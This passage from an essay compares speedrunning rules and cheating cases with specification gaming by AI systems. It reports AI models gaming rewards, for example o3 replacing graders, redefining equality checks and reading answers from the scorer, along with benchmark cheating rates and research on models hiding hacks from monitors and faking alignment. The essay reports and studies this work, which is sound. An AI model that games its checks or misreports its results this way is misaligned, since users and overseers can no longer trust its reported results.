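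Some people defend strategic fouls because they take skill, but a rule that required skill would also forbid some ordinary play. In the action game *Devil May Cry*, players can legitimately use an item called Holy Water to kill every enemy on the screen, which takes no skill. Judging tricks by how good they look works no better. In *The Wind Waker*, runners spend a couple of minutes building up speed in the water by turning Link back and forth and pausing the game at every turn.

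### What is true in Hyrule

Ricksand's own proposal is that a glitchless run may use a mechanic only if it does not contradict what is true in the game's fictional world. He means the world's natural laws and not its plot, because a rule against contradicting the plot would force runners to follow the designers' route. In Hyrule, where Zelda games are set, an explosion throws back anyone who stands too close, so a bomb jump is legal even though the story never shows Link doing one. No law of nature makes Link visit the temples in order, so he may skip them. Cheat codes are illegal because nothing in the story suggests that Link is invincible.

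| Principle | Deathwarp | Bomb jump | Walking through a solid wall | Cheat code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finesse run | No | No | No | No, by definition |
| Formalism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conventionalism | If players agree | If players agree | If players agree | If players agree |
| Interpretivism | No | No | No | No |
| Ricksand's test | Unclear | Yes | No | No |

His test separates bomb jumps from glitches and cheat codes without a vote, which none of the others can do. It would also have settled the Gate Skip dispute in favour of allowing the skip, since Link crosses the gate with a bomb and a sword. It would probably not allow the climb up Death Mountain in SwordlessLink's shorter run, where Link stands on the side of a wall.

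Ricksand uses deathwarping against the other theories but doesn't apply his own test to it. If people in Hyrule normally stay dead, then Link dying in a forest and waking up at its entrance contradicts the fiction, and the test bans a technique that glitchless runners have always accepted. Ricksand could reply that dying and continuing are part of the game's controls and not events in the story, but then he would need another reason to ban cheat codes, which are not events in the story either. Saving and resetting to move Link raises the same problem.

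Ricksand admits several other gaps. He isn't sure whether Link could really jump further by swinging his sword in mid-air, though he suggests that the sword's weight might carry him. The test doesn't work for abstract games, which have no fictional world. Fans might also claim that the glitches in *Ocarina of Time* are magic. He answers that players should interpret a work in the way it calls for, without adding anything. This is reasonable, but his test still depends on knowing which walls are solid in the fiction. He had criticised Scully-Blaker for assuming that players expect walls to be solid, pointing out that one dungeon in the game is full of false walls that Link has to walk through.

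It also matters whose intentions determine what is true in the game's world. If the real designers' intentions counted, a glitch would become legal whenever they had left it in on purpose, as Nintendo's programmers did in the 2011 remake. Ricksand prefers a hypothetical designer whose intentions people infer from the game itself. A flaw that looks out of place then stays illegal even if someone at Nintendo liked it and kept it.

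His principle would disqualify most of the glitchless runs on the leaderboards. He accepts this, because votes can also disqualify old runs and runners are used to relearning games when someone finds a new trick. The 2023 *Ocarina of Time* rules and the 2025 *Majora's Mask* rules are still lists that players voted on. SwordlessLink conceded to Slowking that the definition was "nebulous" and probably inconsistent in places, but said it was "good enough for me" because active runners had agreed on it.

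## Do players game the community's own rules?

Runners sometimes treat their community's rules the way they treat a game's code, following the wording while ignoring the purpose. Communities usually respond by changing the rule, and sometimes they find the loophole funny. They are much harsher on hardware tampering and faked runs. A player who uses a loophole shows everyone what happened and argues that it should count. Tilting a cartridge in its slot, however, changes the game by some means other than playing it, and splicing a video deceives the moderators.

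### Eleven exits

When Mario finishes a level of *Super Mario World*, he opens an exit to another part of the map. The game has 96 exits, and the quickest route the designers provided, through a hidden set of levels called Star World, needs only 11 of them. Live runners race this route in a category called 11 Exit, while runs that jump to the credits have a separate category called 0 Exit.

SethBling, the first person to do the credits warp by hand, also used code execution in 11 Exit. In a run from 2015 or 2016, he used ordinary button presses to write a small program into the game's memory, which let him end the current stage on demand. Santilli, who keeps a list of notable glitched runs, calls it an "exit stage now" function and writes that the rules of 11 Exit did not forbid it at first. The run still had its 11 exits, but Mario no longer had to reach the end of a level to open one.

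In the Speedrun.com thread *11 exit code injection*, a player reported the run and asked whether it would get a subcategory, a new category or a ban. Someone suggested a miscellaneous category. The official answer was to ban code execution everywhere except 0 Exit, with "no point in creating yet another category". Communities often split a category after such a large discovery, but these runners already had 0 Exit for code execution. An 11-exit category for code execution would also have been strange, because a player who can end any stage at will has no particular reason to end 11 of them.

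Another player then asked about the cloud, an item that Mario can fly in. Runners get it with a glitch in which Yoshi eats a Charging Chuck, which also makes the game run stray data as code. The player was told that runners may use the cloud because the code execution is unavoidable and they gain nothing from it. The community made this exception to encourage new discoveries, since many tricks with the Chuck have the same side effect. So the ban applies only when runners benefit from code execution, and moderators have to know how a trick works to enforce it.

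The loophole should not have surprised anyone, because an April Fools' submission had already joked about it. In *Submission #4252*, Masterjun (2014) finished 11 exits in 8:07.53, compared with 9:57.82 for the published tool-assisted run. He had written a program to move Mario with the third and fourth controllers, but as part of the joke he denied this in his notes and insisted that there really were 11 exits.

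Nach, who judged the run on TASVideos, considered six verdicts in the same spirit, including publishing it on an imaginary paid site called TASVideos Pro. But he had a serious argument for rejecting it. Once a player adds code to the game, he asked, why stop at moving Mario within levels, and why finish these 11 exits in particular? He thought any run that adds code should compete with the fastest run of the game, and this one was slower.

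Patashu argued more generally in the same discussion that if a game allows code execution or something equally strong, every other category needs a list of banned glitches, because a goal alone no longer keeps players on the intended route. His example was a six-minute "warpless" run of *Pokémon Yellow*. The player uses code execution, then walks to the final opponents and straight past them, so the run is still warpless.

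The same technique causes no such problem when the category's name includes it. IgorOliveira666 (2025), in *Submission #9589*, finished all 96 exits in 56:44.01 with a program that sets Mario's speed to the highest value the game can store whenever the player presses a shoulder button. The submission's title includes "arbitrary code execution", so nobody could mistake it for an attempt on the ordinary 96-exit record. The maker still expected the category to be a bit controversial.

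### A rule against gaming the rules

TASVideos has a general warning against exploiting loopholes that its judges haven't thought of. Speedruns in its Alternative class don't have to be entertaining, as long as their goal is clear, objective and not arbitrary. A player who can't beat any existing record could therefore invent a goal that nobody has tried and automatically hold the record for it. To discourage this, TASVideos tells players in its rules not to "game the system to get a 'free publication'".

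They repeat the warning for the Events class, which accepts runs the site could not otherwise publish, and require the event to have some "common sense notability". Without that requirement, a player could presumably get almost anything published by showing it to a few friends and calling that an event.

The warning is a standard rather than a precise rule, much like the "spirit of the category" clause in *Prince of Persia: The Lost Crown*. Both leave a player with an odd idea unsure in advance whether it will be allowed. According to the rules, players needn't worry unless they are deliberately trying to game the system. But judges can't know a player's intent, so they probably have to rely on a neighbouring rule, which calls for "significantly different gameplay" from what the site already has.

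A standard like this is most useful while a loophole is new, before the site can add a specific rule against it. According to the rules page, TASVideos will change its rules particularly when it receives submissions that challenge them. The penalties also suggest that the site does not regard loophole-hunting as dishonest, since it bans plagiarists indefinitely, but a player who games the system loses a publication.

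### Tilted cartridges and turbo buttons

The rules on hardware can look inconsistent. A runner may corrupt the memory of *Ocarina of Time* to make the credits play, but may not pull up one side of the cartridge, even to make Link glitch in a smaller way. Runners call the tilted cartridge a "crooked cart", and it presumably disturbs the electrical contacts so that the console reads the wrong data. ZeldaSpeedRuns bans this, along with other physical manipulation of a console.

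These bans must depend on how the player produces a trick rather than how powerful it is, since the legal one is far more powerful. Hemmingsen argues that the controller does much of what rules do in sport. Footballers are in the same physical world as the ball, so the rules have to say which movements are legal. A runner is outside Link's world and can legitimately act on it only through the controller. If runners could act on the game in any way they liked, the most efficient run would be to make the console load the ending directly, which would leave no contest.

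This also explains some bans that "code is law" can't. The code of *Super Mario Bros.* accepts left and right inputs at the same time, but live runners may not use a controller that can send both at once, because an ordinary direction pad can't.

There is also a practical reason to forbid tilting the cartridge. A glitch made of button presses should work for anyone with the same version of the game, and a TAS maker can store it in a file and replay it. A tilt depends on the particular console and cartridge, and a video of the screen doesn't show it. For example, nobody can tell from the video whether a badly seated cartridge caused the upwarp in *Super Mario 64*. If it did, the runner accidentally did what other communities forbid.

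Turbo buttons and macros (recorded sequences of inputs that play back at one press) work through the controller but do part of the player's job. *Leaderboard Rules and Requirements*, for a Super Nintendo game that is probably *Yoshi's Island*, bans both. It also bans scripts and memory viewers, which show values the game hides, such as the state of its random number generator. Runners may still manipulate that generator without a memory viewer. Hemmingsen describes, for example, how *Final Fantasy VII* players open and close the menu in certain places to avoid supposedly random fights.

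Communities allow some hardware changes. The ZeldaSpeedRuns rules ban modifications that give a controller "new functionality", but runners may fit a longer analog stick, use a more comfortable controller or remove the springs from the shoulder buttons. They may also modify a console to play games from another region. The distinction between comfort and function isn't very sharp, since a button without a spring may well be quicker to press.

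Emulators are another problem, because one that runs faster than the console gives its user an advantage. No emulator accurately reproduces the special chip in the game's cartridge (probably *Yoshi's Island*). The moderators therefore accept only emulators that lag at least as much as the console, so that any inaccuracy slows the runner down.

### Spliced videos and altered odds

Splicing means presenting parts of different attempts as one run. The same leaderboard requires one continuous video with full game audio for any time in the top 15, presumably because a cut is easier to hear than to see. If an unknown player submits a very fast time without a video, the moderators look for other evidence that the player is capable of it. Moderators are also not allowed to verify their own runs.

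Even a genuine video shows only the game, not whether the console has been modified. When Hackaday's *Reprogramming Super Mario World from Inside* (2015) covered SethBling's credits warp, readers discussed whether his console was unmodified. One pointed out that the console wasn't on screen, and that seeing it wouldn't have proved much anyway.

In 2020 *Minecraft* speedrunning moderators had to judge a run with no visible sign of tampering. Dream, one of the most popular *Minecraft* players on YouTube, had submitted a time of 19:24 in a glitchless category on version 1.16. To reach the last boss, a player needs up to 12 items called eyes of ender, each made from an ender pearl and blaze powder. The fastest way to get pearls is to barter gold with creatures called piglins, which give a random item in return. The powder comes from blaze rods, which monsters called blazes drop half the time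 when killed.

The moderators published a 29-page report on 11 December 2020, according to Dot Esports. A Speedrun.com thread titled *If you British comment on this thread* contains much of its text. The moderators counted every barter and blaze kill in six consecutive livestreams from early October. They give the normal chance of pearls as about 5%. A reader of *Dream Investigation Results* (2020), a post on a statistics blog, gives a more exact figure of 4.73%.

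| | Tries | Normal chance | Expected successes | Dream's successes | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ender pearls | 262 | 4.73% | 12.4 | 42 (16%) | 1 in 180 billion |
| Blaze rods | 305 | 50% | 152.5 | 211 (69%) | 1 in 110 billion |

The last column comes from the binomial distribution. If each try succeeds with probability p, the chance of exactly k successes in n tries is

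C(n, k) × p<sup>k</sup> × (1 − p)<sup>n − k</sup>

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k tries succeed. Adding this up for 42 successes, 43 successes and so on gives the chance of doing at least as well as Dream did.

People examined these streams because Dream seemed lucky, so the uncorrected figures overstate the case against him. If enough people flip coins, someone will get 20 heads in a row, and it would be unfair to accuse that person of using a trick coin. The moderators therefore tried to calculate an upper limit on the probability by making worst-case assumptions about their own methods.

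One correction accounted for when the counting stopped. Dream gave up this category after setting a personal best, which is more likely after good luck, so the data could end on a lucky streak. The moderators imagined a dishonest investigator, Shifty Sam, who recalculates the odds after every barter and stops as soon as they look incriminating enough. They then calculated how likely Sam was to find such an extreme result at any point within the same number of tries.

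They also corrected for the choice of streams. Sam might have searched all of Dream's streams for the luckiest unbroken sequence. With n streams there are n(n + 1)/2 such sequences, so if a sequence has probability p of being this lucky, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − p)<sup>n(n + 1)/2</sup>

With ten streams, for example, there would be 55 sequences, raising the probability from 1 in 180 billion to about 1 in 3.3 billion. The sequences overlap, although the formula assumes they are independent. This does not make the estimate unfair to Dream, because the chance that at least one of 55 things happens cannot exceed the sum of their separate chances.

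The method depends on the six streams being consecutive. PC Gamer's *A brief summary of the cheating scandal surrounding YouTube's biggest Minecraft speedrunner* describes them as six of his luckiest, but selecting streams that way would have required a larger correction. The moderators say the six were the streams since his return to streaming, a starting point they chose because they thought any cheating had probably begun then.

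The moderators also corrected for singling out Dream from all runners and for choosing pearls and rods from all the random events in the game. They compared him with other top runners, whose drop rates were much lower, and checked the game's code for a bug that could explain the results. In their announcement, reposted in *DreamWasTaken Investigation Results*, they rejected the run as illegitimate "beyond any reasonable doubt".

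Dream published a rebuttal by an anonymous expert, whom a commenter under the blog post called, in quotation marks, an "astrophysicist from Harvard". Other commenters put the moderators' final estimate at one in trillions and the expert's at about one in 10 million, though one remembered the expert's figure as closer to one in a million. They argued mostly about whether the runner's decision to stop bartering skewed the results. A runner stops after getting enough pearls, so the bartering in a successful run ends on a success, and the expert thought this introduced a bias. One reader answered that it makes no difference once the runs are added together, because the next run continues the series. Someone who repeatedly flips a coin until it lands on heads still gets heads about half the time overall. Only the last stop in the series matters, and the moderators had already corrected for that.

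The reader was right about this, but the case against Dream didn't depend on it. Suppose only one top runner in 10,000 plays with altered odds, and such a runner usually gets results like these. Even if an honest runner had a one in 10 million chance of being this lucky, altered odds would still be about 1,000 times more likely than luck. The expert nevertheless denied that cheating was an unavoidable conclusion. This was narrowly correct, because the numbers could be used to show that the odds were wrong, but not who had changed them or why.

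About six months after the report, Dream admitted that his game had been modified to change the drop rates, but insisted that this was unintentional. According to PC Gamer's *Minecraft speedrunner Dream admits to accidentally cheating in record-setting run*, he said he had raised the rates, through a plugin after the 1.16 update, so that he could spend less of his challenge videos hunting for pearls and rods. The admission confirmed what the moderators had inferred about the odds, but it didn't settle whether he had meant to deceive anyone, which they couldn't have determined with their method.

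*Minecraft* runners can seek better odds without breaking the rules. They openly choose version 1.16.1, for example, because its piglins give useful items more often. Everyone can play that version, and the moderators know what odds to expect.

### Why do runners ban cheat codes?

Hemmingsen sorts the forbidden acts in speedrunning into hardware modification, code modification, run deception and cheat codes. Most have a permitted counterpart that achieves much the same thing.

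| Kind of act | Forbidden | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware modification | Reading hidden random values with a memory viewer | Influencing the same values through the game's menus |
| Code modification | Typing a command that lets the character walk through a wall | Getting through the same wall with a glitch |
| Run deception | Passing off a spliced video as one attempt | Building a run frame by frame and labelling it as tool-assisted |
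| Cheat codes | Choosing the last level of *Sonic the Hedgehog* with a code | Glitching from near the start of a *Sonic* level to its end |

He thinks communities ban hardware and code modifications because they let a less skilled player beat a more skilled one. The ban on cheat codes is harder to explain, because the programmers put the codes in the game, a player can enter them with an ordinary controller, and a runner who uses one openly deceives nobody.

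Hemmingsen argues that codes aren't banned simply because players enter them before the game starts, and so outside it, since *Grand Theft Auto IV* players enter codes on the hero's mobile phone during play to restore health and ammunition, and every category bans this too. A *Sonic* player could also start the run normally, reset the console and then enter the level code. Resetting can't be what makes that code illegal, because *Ocarina of Time* runners may reset during a run to move Link.

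He also rejects the idea that codes are illegal because they make the game easier. The glitch in *Sonic* skips the level, just as the code skips levels. In *Ocarina of Time*, runners may use a glitch that he says makes Link practically invincible, which is at least as helpful as the health code in *Grand Theft Auto IV*. In his view, the remaining difference is that the designers intended the codes. Only the glitch subverts their plans, so only the glitch belongs in an activity whose central value is subversion. He suggests in a note that a glitch left in on purpose would arguably be a cheat.

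This can't be the whole explanation, because designers also intended players to jump, and nobody bans jumping. Hemmingsen's full claim is that runners ban codes because the codes both undermine the game's skills and were meant to. That still doesn't easily explain the warp zones in *Super Mario Bros.*, which were also meant to reduce the skill a run needs, and do, but have been part of the standard route for decades.

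The makers of *A Hat in Time* promised to leave in exploits that speedrunners found useful. They meant this as a favour, but Hemmingsen's note about deliberate glitches implies that the promise should have made those exploits less acceptable to runners.

The code rules on TASVideos are a better test because they allow only some codes. Players may not use a code to skip ahead or change how the game works, unless it unlocks an item or skill from the game itself. In any category, they may use codes that unlock harder difficulties or bonus content, and codes that add gameplay can have a category of their own. The designers intended all of these codes, so subverting the designers' intent can't be what separates the banned codes from the legal ones. The rules mostly seem to depend on whether a code removes or adds gameplay.

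Fairness explains only some of the community's rules. It is a good reason to ban turbo controllers and altered drop rates, which give one runner an advantage the others lack. But anyone can look up a cheat code, and a race in which everyone used the same one would be fair, though it might be very dull.

Skill distinguishes glitches from codes better than Hemmingsen allows. He finds that the rest of the run needs as much skill after a glitch as after a code, but he leaves out the skill needed to perform the shortcut itself. Someone had to discover the *Sonic* glitch, and each runner has to carry it out under pressure, whereas anyone can enter the level code after reading it once. Warp zones fit this account too, because Mario has to reach them first. The account doesn't work everywhere, since some glitches are easy and TAS makers need no dexterity. But TAS makers still have to find the trick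 and make it work through play, which a level code would let them skip.

The phone in *Grand Theft Auto IV* is still a problem for this view, because dialling a number is also an in-game action.

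## How closely does gaming by AI systems match the human record?

AI systems have found many of the same kinds of exploit as speedrunners. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 cases of specification gaming when they published their post in April 2020. Slime Mold Time Mold's *A Stupid Idea for AI Alignment*, a satirical post about that list, quotes many of the entries, several of which closely resemble video game exploits.

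| Mechanism | Speedrunners | AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers the program can't handle | Mario stands on an invisible copy of the level's floor | An evolved algorithm created forces so large that a physics simulator estimated them as zero, which gave it a perfect score |
| Faulty collision checks | Mario and Link pass through walls | Simulated creatures gained free energy by clapping their body parts together |
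| Full memory | Link's arrows keep a barrier from loading | A program made invalid moves far away on the board until its opponents ran out of memory and crashed |
| Death as transport | Link dies in the forest to get back to its entrance | PlayFun, a program that plays Nintendo games, died in *Bubble Bobble* to reach the place where it would reappear |

The two deliberate deaths are almost the same trick. PlayFun also paused *Tetris* forever to avoid losing, which would be useless to a speedrunner because the run would never end.

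Other entries on the list involve no malfunction. In one, researchers bred simulated creatures for speed, and the creatures grew very tall and moved fast by falling over. The physics worked normally, so this is more like an unintended use than a glitch.

Krakovna and colleagues think the bug itself matters less than the false assumption behind it, which the designer usually didn't realize they were making. The programmers of *Super Mario Bros.* made such an assumption about which way a player would be steering when Mario hit a wall. Like a glitch wiki, the list of AI cases includes only what people happened to notice and contribute, so it can't show how often AI systems game their objectives.

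### Going in circles for points

The best-known early case involves *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing game. The experimenters wanted an AI system to finish the race as quickly as possible, but they also rewarded it for hitting green blocks along the track. It learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark described the case in 2016.

Researchers call such extra payments reward shaping. They use it because a system that gets a reward only at the finish may take very long to learn anything. Krakovna and colleagues point out that shaping can change which strategy earns the most, unless it is "potential-based". In the simplest version, the designer gives each position s a value Φ(s), such as the distance covered so far, and pays for a move from s to s′ by the change in that value:

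F(s, s′) = Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

A boat that goes from A to B to C and back to A then earns

[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0

so circling is worthless. The green blocks lacked this property because the boat kept its points when it came back round. TASVideos has to ban scoring loops by a rule, since its judges can't change how a game awards points, but an AI researcher can change the reward itself.

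Runners who collect points in a loop know they are putting off the ending. The boat's controller could not have known this, because it had no general knowledge of what the objects in the game were or how people meant it to be played. The research organisation METR contrasts this with the language models it now tests, some of which cheat even though they can describe what their designers want.

### Changing the result

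METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) gives several examples from o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics processor, and the scoring code compared the program's output with a known correct answer. o3's program searched the running scorer for the answer the scorer had already computed and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also switched off the step that made the timer wait for the processor to finish, so the program appeared to take almost no time.

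In another task, o3 redefined the equality test so that any comparison with its output came out true. In a programming contest, it replaced the function that graded its solutions with one that always reported success.

The nearest speedrunning counterpart to o3's tricks is the credits warp in *Super Mario World*, which also skips nearly all the work and produces only the result that gets checked. Runners accept the warp because the player performs it through the controller, but they reject runs on a modified console. This distinction is hard to apply to a coding agent because it normally acts by writing code, as a runner acts by pressing buttons, and in METR's examples that code could access the scorer directly. A rule that allowed everything done through the normal controls would therefore have allowed all three of o3's tricks.

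### How often do language models do it?

How often AI systems game their objectives depends heavily on the task. METR found that an early version of o3 hacked in 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a set of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, hacking was more than 43 times as common, and on one of these tasks o3 hacked at some point in every run. METR suggests hacking was more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring function, though those tasks were also harder and used different software around the model.

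These figures may be too low. METR looked for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench and used another model to flag suspicious runs on HCAST, then checked the flagged runs by hand. When it tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, each missed cases that the other found.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* reports a broader test with eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding. In one, the model has to record sales, but the valid ones don't add up to its quota. In another, it has to answer a set of questions, but the file for one question is empty. The model games this task if it makes up an answer without mentioning the empty file. All the leading models in the study gamed most settings at least some of the time. Grok 4 did it most, and the two Claude models, Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, did it least.

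The researchers also compared four pairs of models to measure the effect of reasoning training. In each pair, the second model was made by training the first with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. The second model gamed its tasks more often in every pair, by between 32% and 170% in relative terms. The average increase was larger on coding tasks (301%) than on the others (43%), perhaps because much of the training used coding problems. Part of the increase may only reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models made too little progress on the harder tasks to have a chance to cheat.

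A third test, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), found much lower rates, ranging from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The related DeepSeek-V3, which had not had the same reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, treats the comparison between the two DeepSeek models as suggestive evidence about one family of models and warns against combining rates from different tests. The warning is sensible because the tests offer different opportunities to cheat and define cheating differently, and counts of glitches from different wikis have the same problem.

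Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) studied newer models in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They checked whether agents had really solved their tasks in 3,810 passing runs from five benchmarks. They counted a pass as a violation only if there was evidence that the agent had knowingly used a specific trick that affected, or was meant to affect, the grade. Language models did most of the judging. Two of the researchers also sorted a sample of 39 passing runs into legitimate, unearned and violation. They agreed on 31, and the automated judges matched them on all 31.

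The biggest changes were on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering benchmark where agents often cheated by finding the reference solution in the project's version history.

| Model | Tasks with a violation | Tasks compared | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 4 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 71 | 104 | 68% |
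| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 96 | 0% |

So the latest releases do not fit the idea that more capable models simply cheat more. The table is only descriptive, though, because Luo and colleagues did not give every model the same access to the internet or to version histories. A task also counts as a violation if the model cheated in any passing attempt, so models with more attempts had more chances to record one.

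The table does not include tasks that a model failed, and a model that stops cheating may start failing. Fable 5.1 passed 13 fewer tasks than Fable 5, and Fable 5 had cheated on 12 of those 13. This explains only a small part of the fall in the cheating rate, because on the 36 tasks that both models passed, Fable 5 cheated on 24 and Fable 5.1 on four.

METR warned in 2025 that a fall in obvious hacking would need careful checking. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor detects cheating, the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor can't detect. Nothing in the audit suggests this happened with the newest models, but judges who look for evidence in recorded runs would probably miss well-hidden cases.

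### Closing the route or protecting the answer

Luo and colleagues also repaired some of the tasks. In one case, they blocked the exploit an agent had used and confirmed that it no longer worked, but an agent could still get the same protected information another way. Something similar happened in speedrunning, where the remake of *The Wind Waker* removed the super swimming exploit but introduced another, item sliding.

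They therefore added a second test, having new agents attempt the repaired task and judging any passes by the original standard. None of the attempts on the final versions reached the protected information, and every pass was legitimate. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only three case studies. Runners took 17 years to get past the barrier in the original *Wind Waker*, so a few failed attempts can't show that no route exists.

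Other researchers look for benchmark flaws before any agent has exploited them. Luo and colleagues describe BenchJack, an auditing system that got near-perfect scores on nine of ten benchmarks without solving the intended tasks. Its results are roughly comparable to a tool-assisted run of a game, since both show what the code permits. Finding out what models do with such flaws still requires examining the models' own runs.

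### Does permission matter?

Speedrunners may use glitches unless a rule forbids them. METR tested whether o3 would still exploit a task when told not to, adding different instructions to the task and running the model 20 times with each version. Instructions to use the intended method, not to cheat or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to hack in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with real-world consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs.

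In one of the clearest cases, o3's gaming doesn't seem to have come from misunderstanding what the user wanted. After o3 produced a plan to take the answer from the scorer, METR asked whether the plan fitted the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. On some other tasks, though, it reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted.

Instructions worked better in the study with eight settings. Telling models not to exploit a particular feature of a task substantially reduced gaming, as did letting them give up on a task they couldn't do, but neither stopped it completely. Both results can be right, because METR tested one model on one task where it was already very likely to hack, while the later study tested several models on a wide range of tasks.

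METR says models may treat its tests as a game in which finding an unconventional solution is part of the challenge, which would make them more like speedrunners. But METR also paid people to do its tasks, with more money for better scores, and knew of only one who had cheated in the way the models did. It adds that people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and that a few did so. On the question of permission, METR's paid participants are a better comparison than speedrunners, because they had a reason to cheat and nobody had told them it was allowed.

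Permission during training seems to have a different effect. In November 2025 Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid reported that a model which learned to hack its coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by sabotaging code and pretending to share its developers' aims. When they told the model during training that hacking was acceptable, it still learned to hack, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. One explanation is that a model which hacks against its instructions learns to act like a cheat in general, while a model with permission learns only a way to do the task.

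Speedrunning fits this explanation loosely. A runner can corrupt a game's memory and still submit an honest video, because using a glitch in a category that allows it breaks no promise to anyone. But people who enjoy glitches chose the hobby, and nobody has compared them with similar people who had to exploit games without permission. The purpose of the permission also differs. Runners allow glitches because they want to see them, while the Anthropic researchers used permission to limit the damage from hacking that developers would still prefer to avoid.

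### A speedrun for training language models

Machine-learning researchers have their own speedrun, in which the objective is a number computed by code and some of the entrants are AI agents. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants use eight Nvidia H100 processors to train a small language model as fast as possible until its loss on a fixed set of web text falls to 3.28. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. At a loss of 3.28, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens is e<sup>−3.28</sup>, or about 3.8%.

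*Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) has a short list of rules. As in a speedrunning community, any technique the organisers haven't banned is "fair game". Each restriction bans a way to get a better time without better training.

| Rule | Shortcut it prevents |
|---|---|
| Entrants may not change the streams of training and test tokens | Using easier text, or splitting the text into tokens differently |
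| They must show, at a significance level of p < 0.01, that the average loss is no more than 3.28 | Submitting one lucky run |
| The warm-up before the clock starts must use dummy data | Getting ten steps of real training for free |
| They may not add settings to the compiler, which turns the training code into a faster program | Spending a long time on preparation that the clock doesn't count |

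The organisers added the last two rules after the 21st record, in early 2025. They banned a compiler setting that took about 25 minutes of untimed preparation and saved about three seconds of timed training. Speedrunners make a similar trade when they spend real time in menus to improve their in-game time. Under the new rules, the 21st record went from 2.933 minutes to 2.997. The organisers said they banned the setting because compiling could take over half an hour, so they may have worried more about convenience than fairness. They still allow it in a separate contest for a larger model.

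Another change loosened the rules. In early 2025, *Modded-NanoGPT* required every entrant to prove that their average loss met the target. The organisers later waived this for people who only made the code run faster, since such changes shouldn't affect what the model learns. An entrant then found that at least two of records 22 to 25, and probably all four, had an average loss of 3.281, just above the target. Keller Jordan, who runs the contest, blamed a change of his own and let the records stand. Nobody had tried to cheat, but the error had gone unnoticed because the test was waived.

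One run from January 2025 finished in 2.77 minutes, well under the record at the time, by splitting the text into tokens more efficiently. It broke the rule on data, so it isn't a record, but the organisers list it as a notable run because they found it interesting. TASVideos keeps its Playground for much the same reason.

The contest has also produced useful research. METR (2026) counted 77 records by March 2026, which had cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. One of them introduced Muon, a method for updating a model during training, which developers have since used in much larger models. Unlike skipping a dungeon in a game, which avoids what the designers wanted, a faster way to reach the target loss is usually a better way to train a small model. Jordan admits that some of the methods probably won't work for large models.

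Entrants still aim for the target loss itself. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes how a team looked for changes that lowered the loss a little, so that they could stop training sooner and finish just under 3.28. Cutting 30 steps from the existing method gave a loss of 3.283, which missed the target. With a small change to the model, the shorter run reached 3.279, and the team submitted a time of 81.2 seconds.

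### AI agents in the contest

In 2025 the NanoGPT records also became a test for AI agents. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, gave agents the code for one record and asked them to match the next, in 19 separate tasks. They measured the share of the improvement that an agent recovered:

FSR = (t<sub>i</sub> − t′<sub>i+1</sub>) / (t<sub>i</sub> − t<sub>i+1</sub>)

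Here t<sub>i</sub> is the old record, t<sub>i+1</sub> the next human record and t′<sub>i+1</sub> the agent's time. If people had cut the time from ten minutes to eight and the agent reached nine, it would score 50%. Without hints, no agent averaged more than 20%. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3-mini, averaged about 46% when given a description of the improvement in three formats, including pseudocode.

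Those results are now out of date. In May 2026 the company Prime Intellect let two coding agents work for two weeks on another version of the contest. Entrants in this version try to reach the target in the fewest steps, and may change only the training method and a few settings. According to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the agents made about 10,000 runs, and the best run needed 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human record.

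The agents were good at tuning and combining known methods, but their new ideas did not improve the record. The same seems to be true of most automated search in tool-assisted speedruns. Prime Intellect's staff sometimes had to intervene because the agents were breaking the contest's rules, though the company doesn't describe how. Entries have to pass a statistical test against "seed hacking", which means repeating a run with different random starting values and submitting a lucky one. *Minecraft* moderators had to correct for the same kind of selection when they calculated Dream's odds.

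A similar contest that OpenAI ran in 2026 had rules that left more room for gaming. Entrants had ten minutes to train a model that fitted into 16 megabytes and predicted text as well as possible. Mintlify's *record submissions* encouraged them to push evaluation methods "as aggressively as training methods". The contest's questions and answers on Mintlify also reserved the right to disqualify runs not in the spirit of the challenge. Entrants were therefore allowed to exploit the evaluation, but had no clear limit on how far they could go.

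One of them, Anthony Maio, recounts in *Return to the Competition* that the organisers retroactively banned a technique on the day he published an article about his success with it. He then used a method that fits a few numbers to each piece of text before scoring the model on that same text. This improved his score from 1.12 to 0.74 bits per byte, where lower is better, without changing how he trained the model. Other entrants objected that the method used the answers to make the predictions. When he let it adjust only to text it had already scored, he got 1.18, slightly worse than the 1.16 he got without it. He had an even better score from the original method but did not submit it because he thought it went too far.

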